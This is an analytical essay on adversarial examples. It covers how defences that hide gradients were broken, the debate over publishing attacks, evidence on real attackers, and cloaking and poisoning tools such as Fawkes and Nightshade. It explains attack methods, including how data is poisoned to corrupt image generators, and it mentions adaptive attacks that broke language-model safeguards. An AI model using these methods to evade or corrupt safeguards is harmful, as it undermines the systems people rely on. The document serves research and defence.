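Randomness can hide a gradient too. If a defence resizes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient at one size is unreliable at another, so the attacker has to average the gradient over many random draws. Other defences first use a second network to clean the image over many rounds of computation. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit as it passes back through those rounds, so the attacker has to approximate it or search over a different set of variables.

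Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still sometimes fails;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign on the list in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made for another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence reduced it only to 80%. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence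 can show none of the signs and still owe its results to hidden gradients. Researchers therefore still need to try to break a defence even if it passes a published checklist.

### The record of broken defences

Defensive distillation was an early and prominent case. Its designers, including Papernot and McDaniel, trained two networks in sequence. The first learns the task and outputs probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a digit is a 7 and a 20% chance that it is a 1. The second learns from those probabilities instead of from definite labels. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant T, the "temperature", before a final softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. T goes back to 1 when the finished network is in use. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense resisted both the fast gradient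 sign method and the attack used in its original tests.

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained the apparent success. Because training divides the class scores by a T of 100, the network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual in order to give confident answers. When T returns to 1, these large scores are no longer scaled down. With two classes, a gap of 4 between the scores gives the leading class a probability of 0.98, while a gap of 400 gives it a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. A small change to a pixel doesn't alter that rounded value, so the gradient vanishes.

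Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change which score is largest, so an input that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. On handwritten digits, the older attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time against distillation. With the rescaling and two other small changes, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks, and offered them as a benchmark for future defences.

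By 2018 many designers were testing against strong iterative attacks, and several reported that their defences held. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR that year that claimed white-box security without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model. The two defences that held were both forms of adversarial training. OpenAI had warned in 2017 that adversarial training could also hide gradients, but Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of this in Mądry and colleagues' version.

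Some designers of defences had ruled out the attack that later worked. Xie and colleagues, who resized and padded images at random, wrote that an attack over a larger set of random patterns would be "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the patterns later cut their model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another group had tested a randomised network only against an attack that took a single gradient step.

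After these failures, researchers came to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Florian Tramèr and his co-authors report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers including such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, they attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the performance of every one to well below what had been claimed. The designers had usually copied an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without working out what their own defence required.

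| Defence | What its designers reported | Under the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018) | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression (2018) | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images first (2018) | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (2020) | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (2019) | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version (2020) | 55% | 37% |

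The figures are accuracies under attack. Athalye and colleagues tested the three defences from 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues tested the others. The rows aren't comparable because the defences used different images and budgets.

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers deliberately made the gradient useless to attackers. The network's output jumps between plateaus as the image changes, so the gradient on one plateau doesn't help predict the next. Tramèr and colleagues found the general slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 randomly displaced points. Asymmetrical adversarial training was much better designed, and they at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It trains a separate detector for each class, and its designers' own attack wasted part of the perturbation budget because it didn't concentrate on the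 one detector it had to fool.

Tramèr and colleagues could find the flaw in a 2019 detector only by reading its source code. The detector flags an image as adversarial partly by counting how many attack steps it takes to change the label. They noticed that two versions of the designers' attack, which normally perform almost equally, had success rates of 8.5% and over 32%. The code left out the sign operation in projected gradient descent, both in the test and in the detector itself. Their own attack then cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without setting off the detector. All thirteen teams whose defenses they studied had released their code or supplied it on request.

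This record has limits as evidence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Publication also didn't stop people from repeating old mistakes, since k-winners-take-all hid its gradients two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why this fails. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four papers that broke these defences. If few people can do such work, others need to learn how. Tramèr and colleagues make this argument, and they published their false starts and reasoning because earlier papers had presented only the final, successful attack.

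The record arguably supports independent testing rather than publication, since trusted experts testing in private might well have found the same flaws. But all of these papers had already passed expert review at a leading conference, and nobody knew in advance who would find the flaws. Readers would also have no way to check a private verdict, which was the problem with the original claims.

### What those who release attacks say about the risk

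*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* ends with a statement on its broader impact. The researchers notified the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing, and twelve replied and confirmed the results were accurate. The researchers did not believe any system in use relied on these defences. They accepted the risk of misuse, but wrote that the help the paper gives designers "significantly outweighs the help that it may provide an actual malicious actor".

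That judgement is plausible, but it comes from people with an interest in publishing, and they did not measure either side of the comparison. There were no known users to protect, so publishing did little immediate harm, and the designers learned that their defences did not work. The team also released the code for all its attacks so that others could repeat the tests.

The security firm Endgame, now part of Elastic, published tools closer to commercial products. One was a program that learns by trial and error how to alter a malicious file so that a machine learning detector lets it through. Another was EMBER, a dataset for training malware detectors, released with a finished detector. Endgame researchers, some of whom had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use, defended these releases in *Why we release our security research* in February 2019, a week after OpenAI withheld the full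 version of its text generator GPT-2.

They acknowledge that both could help an attacker, but write that the evasion program targeted a "likeness" of commercial detectors, not a copy of any one of them, and that they published the best defence they knew of alongside it. An attacker would have needed to do a lot of work to use the program, and had easier ways to get past a company's security. They also recommend discussing a release beforehand with people who have no stake in it, giving affected parties early notice, and accepting public criticism afterwards.

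Endgame had a commercial interest in making this case, because it sold protection against malware and publishing research helped to advertise its expertise. It offers no figures on who used the tools or whether other companies' detectors improved. If criminals had easier methods and little use for the program, publishing it was less risky, but defenders also needed the warning less urgently. Endgame does not argue for releasing everything. Its researchers suggest that anyone who thinks their own model is dangerous should be able to submit it for review before publication, and that reviewers who agree should publish a report with a plan for reducing the harm. This is close to the pre-publication review that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

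### Robust accuracy in 2026

Public attacks have also given the field a common measure of robustness. RobustBench, an online ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. In its late 2020 edition, the best model had a robust accuracy of 65.87% on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model had 44.04%, and four published defences scored below 2%.

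Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used the ranking to compare defended models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on each collection performed as follows:

| Image collection | Budget ε | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
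| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The best model in the ranking still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, even though people barely notice the changes to them. The ranking's accuracy figures are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. They may also miss recent progress, because the newest model listed dates from 2024.

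The loss of accuracy on unaltered images matters to a company deciding whether to use such a model. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow suggests working out how often a model would have to face attacks for the defence to be worthwhile. Suppose that the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The robust model loses 12.2 percentage points on ordinary images and gains 62.12 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 16% of its inputs are adversarial. Few image classifiers face that many. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. Part of the 12.2-point loss also reflects a difference in architecture. Bunzel found that defended ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary models of the same architecture.

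A fixed test encourages designers to build defences that beat only that test. Of the four defences tested by both AutoAttack and Tramèr and colleagues, AutoAttack fully broke only two, while Tramèr and colleagues broke all four. *RobustBench* therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the models it lists.

Recent findings on adaptive attacks resemble earlier ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability to large models. Adversarial training gives little protection outside the threat model used in training. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, has a proof of robustness, but usually only for perturbations too small for a person to notice, and it needs a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports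 that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke twelve well-known safeguards for language models.

Research on privacy has made the same mistake. A model inversion attack reconstructs private training data from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that designers of defences had been altering the gradients these attacks depend on, then testing against attacks that didn't adjust for the change. Attacks adapted in simple ways recovered substantially more of the private data.

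AI systems may soon do some of this testing. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models published defences to break on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. If the rate rises, designers will be able to test a defence thoroughly before they publish it, and attackers will need less skill to break one already in use.

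### Academic defences and commercial products

An obvious objection is that breaking a defence in a research paper harms nobody, but breaking a product might. The 2020 impact statement relied on this difference. Goodfellow has said that the contest over small perturbations is a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". Most of the attacks in the record are white-box attacks, which outsiders can rarely make. Athalye and colleagues say that one of the defences they broke might be harder to break if the attacker didn't know exactly how it processed images.

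Publishing an attack on a defence that exists only on paper can expose its flaws before anyone relies on it. A company that had installed defensive distillation because of its reported 0.5% attack success rate would have gained almost no security, and its customers would have borne the risk. Keeping a product's design secret is also weak protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that designers should assume, at a minimum, that an attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query the model.

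Publishing attack methods gives attackers some help. Averaging gradients, or replacing a step function with a smooth approximation, works as well on a commercial classifier as on an academic one if the attacker has the model or a good substitute. Advocates of openness have to accept this risk, but designers need the same methods to show that a defence does more than hide the gradient.

Publishing a working attack on a named product is harder to justify on these grounds. The vendor can test a fix privately, and outside researchers can study evasion without a file that evades a current malware detector. But customers need an independent check on a vendor's claim that its detector is secure, and given the record of academic defences, they have little reason to trust the designer's own tests. Researchers would provide that check by notifying the vendor and then publishing the finding, even if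 they withheld the working files and the vendor never fully fixed the flaw.

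## The case that the threat is overstated

The arguments for security review and for open publication both assume that somebody would want to use these attacks. Other researchers doubt this, at least for the small perturbations that most papers study. They complain that papers call such perturbations a security danger without plausibly explaining who would make the attack, what they would gain, and why they would choose this method over an easier one.

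Justin Gilmer of Google, Goodfellow and three colleagues made this complaint in 2018 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen ordinary input and may change it only within a small limit. They knew of no applied work under these rules that both tried to secure a real system and worked out who might attack it.

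### What an attacker has to hide

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they may change or supply, and look for a real product or service that matches each class.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to escape copyright detection |
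| Anything that a person would take for a normal input | A voicemail that gives hidden commands to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The rules in the defence papers come closest to the first row, the only one without a convincing example. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can make a visible one. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Spammers write their messages from scratch to get past the filter, rather than altering a given message.

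A defence against small perturbations may not stop attackers who can make larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. They changed the background freely but left each digit and the pixels close to it alone, so that a person could still read the digit. The model's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, which required no gradients or knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time they caused an error within six queries.

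### The usual examples

Some papers name a real target. Gilmer and colleagues examined five common examples of such targets and asked whether someone attacking them would choose a small perturbation over a method that needs no machine learning.

The most common example is a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A fallen sign defeats the classifier every time, in any light, while a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's own model. Researchers who have tested altered road signs made conspicuous changes to them. Self-driving cars also have to cope with missing signs, because wind blows some down.

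A licence plate altered to confuse a traffic camera would not fool a person who checked the photograph, but a retractable cover would defeat both. A cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount has the same weakness, because a bank teller can compare the image with the transaction and reverse it. An attacker at a face recognition gate with a guard beside it would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

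Malware detectors face many real attackers, but these attackers don't keep to the limits assumed in papers on adversarial examples. They can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, and the more sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part.

Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker may not need to alter anything. Every model makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the attacker can keep submitting ordinary inputs until one gets through, and many defences make this easier by raising the ordinary error rate. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed on this point, and the paper includes his objection that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors with one calculation. His objection is a good one when an attacker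 needs many successes, but it doesn't explain why that attacker would keep the change to each input small.

### What companies see

Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches. They had some examples of real attackers, such as people who used photographs to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs, and spammers who used images, but no systematic data. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence more systematically in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Their team, which included researchers from two universities, Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then presented three case studies.

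The first describes how Facebook stops spam. Its system has four layers, and a spammer has to pass all of them:

- the first checks whether a program is acting instead of a person;
- the second checks whether the account is fake or stolen;
- the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast;
- the fourth examines the content itself.

The deep learning models that research papers usually attack are in the fourth layer of defense. To build a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did, an attacker would have to send hundreds of queries, but the first layer blocks rapid automated queries. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post.

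This case study explains why an attack on a single classifier may fail against a whole system, but it gives no figures for what each layer catches. It is about people who need to post in bulk. Someone who wants to upload one intimate photograph of a former partner can do it by hand from a real account, so mainly the fourth layer is left to stop it.

In the second case study, researchers looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector used several image classifiers to recognise logos, login forms and page layouts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for people to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial.

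All 100 pages appeared to use simple tricks, and some used more than one. The criminals changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other elements on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the pages probably didn't come from gradient calculations, though they say they can't be certain.

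The study's sampling method weakens this conclusion. It examined only pages that the detector was uncertain about, but a successful attack could have made the detector confidently label a phishing page as safe, and the sample would have excluded that page. So although the study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, it is much weaker evidence that calculated ones are rare.

The third case study concerns the cost of an attack. In a 2021 competition, contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter it, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded completely:

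| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (two scientists from Kaspersky) | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries, and the winners' attack used the fewest. But the winners needed detailed knowledge of web code, and finished a month after the person in third place. Apruzzese and colleagues infer that query counts don't reflect the time and expertise an attack takes. The dates are only a rough guide to effort, since the organisers recorded submission dates rather than hours worked, and the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

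This case also complicates the claim that attackers prefer simple methods. The fourth team probably automated most of its attack. The winners considered building a substitute model but decided against it to save queries. When queries carry no penalty, the more technical method may be easier for the attacker.

A 2020 malware competition, described in an appendix, supports the original claim better. The best detector stopped 77% of the altered malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, largely by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

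Apruzzese and colleagues attribute these findings to economics. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common trait defenders could use to recognise them, rather than calculating an adversarial example. He asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when more common attacks already got through.

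### What the papers study

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Definitions of basic terms also varied between papers. In some, a white-box attacker has the training data, while in others the attacker does not.

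They draw four recommendations from this. Researchers should state what the attacker knows and can do for every component of a system, not only the model. They should estimate the costs to attacker and defender, including human work. Companies and universities should cooperate, for instance through reward schemes with clear rules for outside testers. Researchers should also release their source code, as those behind about half of the 88 papers did, and colleagues should learn from mistakes in it rather than assign blame.

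The last recommendation matters for the publication debate because people who think the threat is small have less reason to withhold code. Apruzzese and colleagues published all 100 evasive phishing pages. But they say that real criminals use the tricks in these pages, so the pages may help a phisher more than most papers on gradient-based attacks would.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

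As Bunzel's ImageNet figures suggest, a robust model can make more mistakes overall than an ordinary one if few inputs are attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a general formula that also counts what each mistake costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy it loses when developers make it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their equation gives the robust model the same error rate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

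cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the harm from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z < A · p. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. That allows a loss of less than one percentage point, and the robust image models that Bunzel compared lost far more. They also misclassified many attacked images, so the formula overstates their benefit.

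The costs are seldom equal. In one of the paper's eight case studies, for example, a government office in China used face recognition to approve invoices for payment. Criminals obtained photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and collected $77 million on false invoices.

As an invented example, suppose the office's ordinary model is 99% accurate and a robust one is 94% accurate. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if attacks exceed about 5% of inputs. But if an ordinary error costs $10 of a clerk's time and a successful fraud costs $10,000, the threshold falls to about one input in 19,000, and the robust model looks worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

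Raff and colleagues would still change the procedure first. They suggest fingerprints or, better, in-person registration, after which the user signs with a cryptographic key. A thief with a stolen photograph wouldn't have the key, so p would fall and the office could keep its more accurate model. A robust model might not have stopped this fraud anyway. A deepfake shows the face of the person it imitates, so matching it to that person isn't the kind of error that adversarial training corrects.

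They recommend defending against evasion in general by limiting who can query a model, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of decisions to estimate p. They rate white-box evasion as impractical against most companies, because an attacker who could steal the model could usually do damage more easily in other ways. They rate evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic, but cite tests in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

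These ratings rest partly on the researchers' own judgement. Their estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation also looks high, since adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as much. They still recommend robust models for high-risk systems at banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build into their own products. They also see few alternatives to robust models where customers have the product on their own computers and can take it apart, as happened with Cylance's malware detector.

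### Research on how models generalise

Much of this research has little to do with attackers. Szegedy and colleagues were studying the properties of neural networks when they found adversarial examples, and many later researchers have used them to learn what a model picks up from its training data. The best-known case is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which suggests that the vulnerability comes from the data.

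"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered training images until an existing network mislabelled them, then recorded the wrong labels as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled a cat. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classified ordinary photographs well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people don't notice them.

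Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a small perturbation can reverse them. In a second experiment, they removed these features from the training images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that networks trained on the remaining features were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. This helps explain why robust models lose accuracy, since they give up information that is useful when nobody is attacking.

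Researchers disagree about how meaningful these features are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with patterns that people do recognise, and uses this finding to make highly effective targeted examples that transfer between models. In the second paper, a better understanding of the features led directly to a stronger attack, which shows how hard it is to separate basic research from attack research.

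Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. That would be more honest where there is no plausible attacker, and it would remove the need to exaggerate a threat. Attackers could still use the code just as easily.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that a successful attack leaves little trace. If a phishing page gets past a detector, the company may never examine it, and if it does, the page looks like any other the detector missed. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that it is extremely difficult to prove whether someone used a gradient. They call for better forensic methods and conclude that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't compute gradients, but it doesn't suggest that they do, and criminals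 who can succeed by blurring a logo have little reason to.

A stronger reply is that the expense of building an attack tool, on which Berlin's argument depends, falls once somebody has published one. The phishing sample dates from July 2022, before AI assistants that write working code were in wide use. In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 test, language models broke some published defences on their own, which suggests that the expertise needed is falling too. Raff and colleagues accept the general point. They expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, and they advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term. None of this shows that criminals have already switched to adversarial attacks.

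The remaining reply concerns the definition of an adversarial example. Under the broad definition, which Gilmer and colleagues use, a phisher who blurs a logo to confuse a classifier has made one, even without calculating a gradient. By this definition, the phishing study found that adversarial examples are common and that criminals make them by hand. In answer to Sophos, Biggio agreed that robustness need not be the company's first priority, but said that automated searches over realistic changes to a file could still find blind spots in complex systems. The sceptics' evidence therefore counts against one method of making adversarial examples, but much less against the idea that attackers exploit the weaknesses of models.

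### Consequences for the dual-use claim

If the replies are right that the effort required now holds attackers back, published methods will become useful to criminals as tools improve, and the concerns of Brundage and colleagues about publication are justified. Reviewers should then look most closely at finished software, because it reduces that effort. If the replies are right only about definitions, the case for review is weaker, since phishers were blurring and distorting text without researchers' help long before these papers appeared.

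If the replies fail, a paper on small perturbations is of little use to a criminal. It still counts as dual-use research, since the definition covers any result that people can put to harmful use, whether or not anyone does. But there would be little reason to delay publication, and the security benefit would shrink along with the risk, because defences would address attacks that nobody makes. Researchers would then have to justify much of the work by what it reveals about how models learn, as with Ilyas and colleagues' experiments.

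## The case that some attacks protect people

People watched by a machine learning system may be better off when it fails. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that whether an attack does harm depends on who runs the system and who is subject to it. Some researchers have used this idea to build free tools that let people alter their own photographs or artwork so that AI systems learn the wrong thing from the images.

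### Who runs the system

Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system the attacker, whatever the system does. Albert and colleagues object that this term hides the person's reasons. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues ask whom it should be safe from, since the deceiver might be a criminal but might also be a pro-democracy protester or an academic investigating the system's training data.

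Their main example is facial recognition. They cite researcher Meredith Whittaker's observation that employers, landlords and police usually deploy it on people with less power than they have. Those people seldom have a say in how it works, and opting out can be difficult. Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the public web, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send an image of their government ID.

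Albert and colleagues describe good uses for three kinds of attack. A photographer could add perturbations to pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. Membership inference, which tests whether a model's training data included a particular record, could help someone decide whether they can sue a facial recognition company. Extracting information from a secret credit-scoring model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it relies on race or gender. A defence that blocks one of these attacks also blocks it for people with good reasons to use it.

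They imagine an arms race to show how such defences could serve repression. A government uses facial recognition against peaceful protesters, who respond by covering part of their faces. The government switches to software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters put on clothing with adversarial patterns, and the government hardens its model against the patterns with a free toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters try adversarial eyeglasses, the government starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk instead.

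Albert and colleagues don't name a government that has followed this sequence, and a government might adopt gait recognition even if nobody resisted. The earlier steps are more convincing, because a model trained to withstand altered images will withstand them no matter who made them. Robustness research can therefore help a repressive government even if the researchers only wanted to make the technology reliable.

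Albert and colleagues base their recommendations on a comparison with commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used to track and silence activists. Campaigners, governments and companies have responded with standards for the spyware industry, and Albert and colleagues want similar standards for companies that sell machine learning systems. These companies would check customers' human rights records, refuse to sell to some customers, and not help any customer harden a system against protesters. Their products would log attacks and might switch themselves off if misused.

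Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary rules have had difficulty stopping abuses of spyware. The comparison also fits sales better than research, because someone who publishes a paper or a free toolkit can't turn people away as a vendor can. Logging attacks is also risky, because a government could use the logs to find out who had tried to avoid recognition.

### How a face cloak works

Cloaking means adding a perturbation to one's own images so that AI systems cannot recognise or imitate them. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a cloaking tool for photographs of faces, designed to stop "trackers", such as Clearview, from collecting people's photographs online and training a model to recognise them.

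A facial recognition model passes each photograph through a feature extractor, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called features. Photographs of the same person should have similar features. Fawkes changes the features while leaving the picture almost unchanged to the eye, in three steps:

1. It searches a public collection for a target, a person whose features are very different from the user's.
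2. For each of the user's photographs, it picks a photograph of the target and calculates a perturbation that brings the two sets of features as close together as possible.
3. The user posts only the cloaked photographs, and removes their name from any uncloaked ones that friends have posted.

If x is the user's photograph, x_T the target's, δ the perturbation and Φ the feature extractor, the second step is to

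minimise over δ the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), with the visible size of δ below ρ

The budget ρ limits how different the two versions look to a person, as estimated by a standard formula, whereas ε caps the change to each pixel.

Suppose each photograph has only two features. Ordinary photographs of Alice are at (8, 1), photographs of Ben are at (6, 3), and the target is at (1, 9). Cloaking moves Alice's posted photographs near the target, to (2, 8), and the tracker's model learns to associate her name with that position. A street camera then takes an ordinary photograph of her, at (8, 1). It is 9.2 units from her cloaked photographs and 2.8 from Ben's, so a model that picks the nearest match identifies her as Ben. This works even if the target isn't in the tracker's database. But if a friend posts one uncloaked photograph of Alice under her name, at (8, 2), the nearest match is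 1 unit away and the model identifies her correctly.

Fawkes is a poisoning attack because it does not alter the street camera's photograph. Wearing adversarial eyeglasses in front of the camera would be an evasion attack.

When the user and the tracker had the same feature extractor, the tracker's model misidentified the user every time. Cloaks worked less well when the extractors differed. Shan and colleagues then applied adversarial training, a method of defence against adversarial examples, to the extractor that Fawkes used. This made the cloaks transfer better and raised protection to at least 95%.

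They also tried three commercial services, uploading 50 photographs of a co-author as training data and testing with 32 uncloaked ones. The table shows the share of test photographs each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from an adversarially trained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
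| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results come from one person's face, and the cloaked tests used only cloaked training photographs. In another experiment, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photographs were uncloaked. Keeping the uncloaked share that low is hard for anyone whose friends, employer or local newspaper also post pictures.

### Cloaks for artwork

Some of the same researchers then turned to style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator (trains it a little further) on as few as 20 works by one artist and then requests new pictures in that artist's style. Face cloaks failed to prevent this. An image generator's features describe objects and their positions as well as style, so much of the limited change a face cloak can make to an image doesn't affect style.

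*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) solves this by having an AI model repaint each work in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, while keeping its content. It then calculates a perturbation that moves the original's features towards those of the repainted version. Because the two pictures show the same things, the perturbation mostly affects style. A generator fine-tuned on the perturbed works learns a style other than the artist's.

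Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare imitations with originals and rate how well the protection had worked. When the researchers used the generator Stable Diffusion to imitate the styles of four living artists, raters judged the protection successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the works had no cloak. The figure was 87.2% when artists could cloak only a quarter of their work, and stayed above 85% when the imitator tried to remove the cloak with noise, compression or retraining. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post work with this amount of perturbation.

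Glaze disrupts only the fine-tuning of one person's copy of a generator, while *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks the base model that everyone's copies come from. Earlier poisoning attacks often needed to corrupt 20% or more of the training data, which is impractical when a model trains on hundreds of millions of images. But only about 0.1% of those images may relate to a given concept, such as "dog", so an attack on one concept has much less data to outweigh.

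To make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, Nightshade generates typical pictures of cats, then perturbs photographs of dogs until their features resemble those of the cats. The photographs still look like dogs to a person and keep their "dog" captions. About 100 such images were enough for most attacks to succeed, and the damage spread to related words such as "puppy". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, with 100 images each, the model also got worse at drawing things they hadn't targeted.

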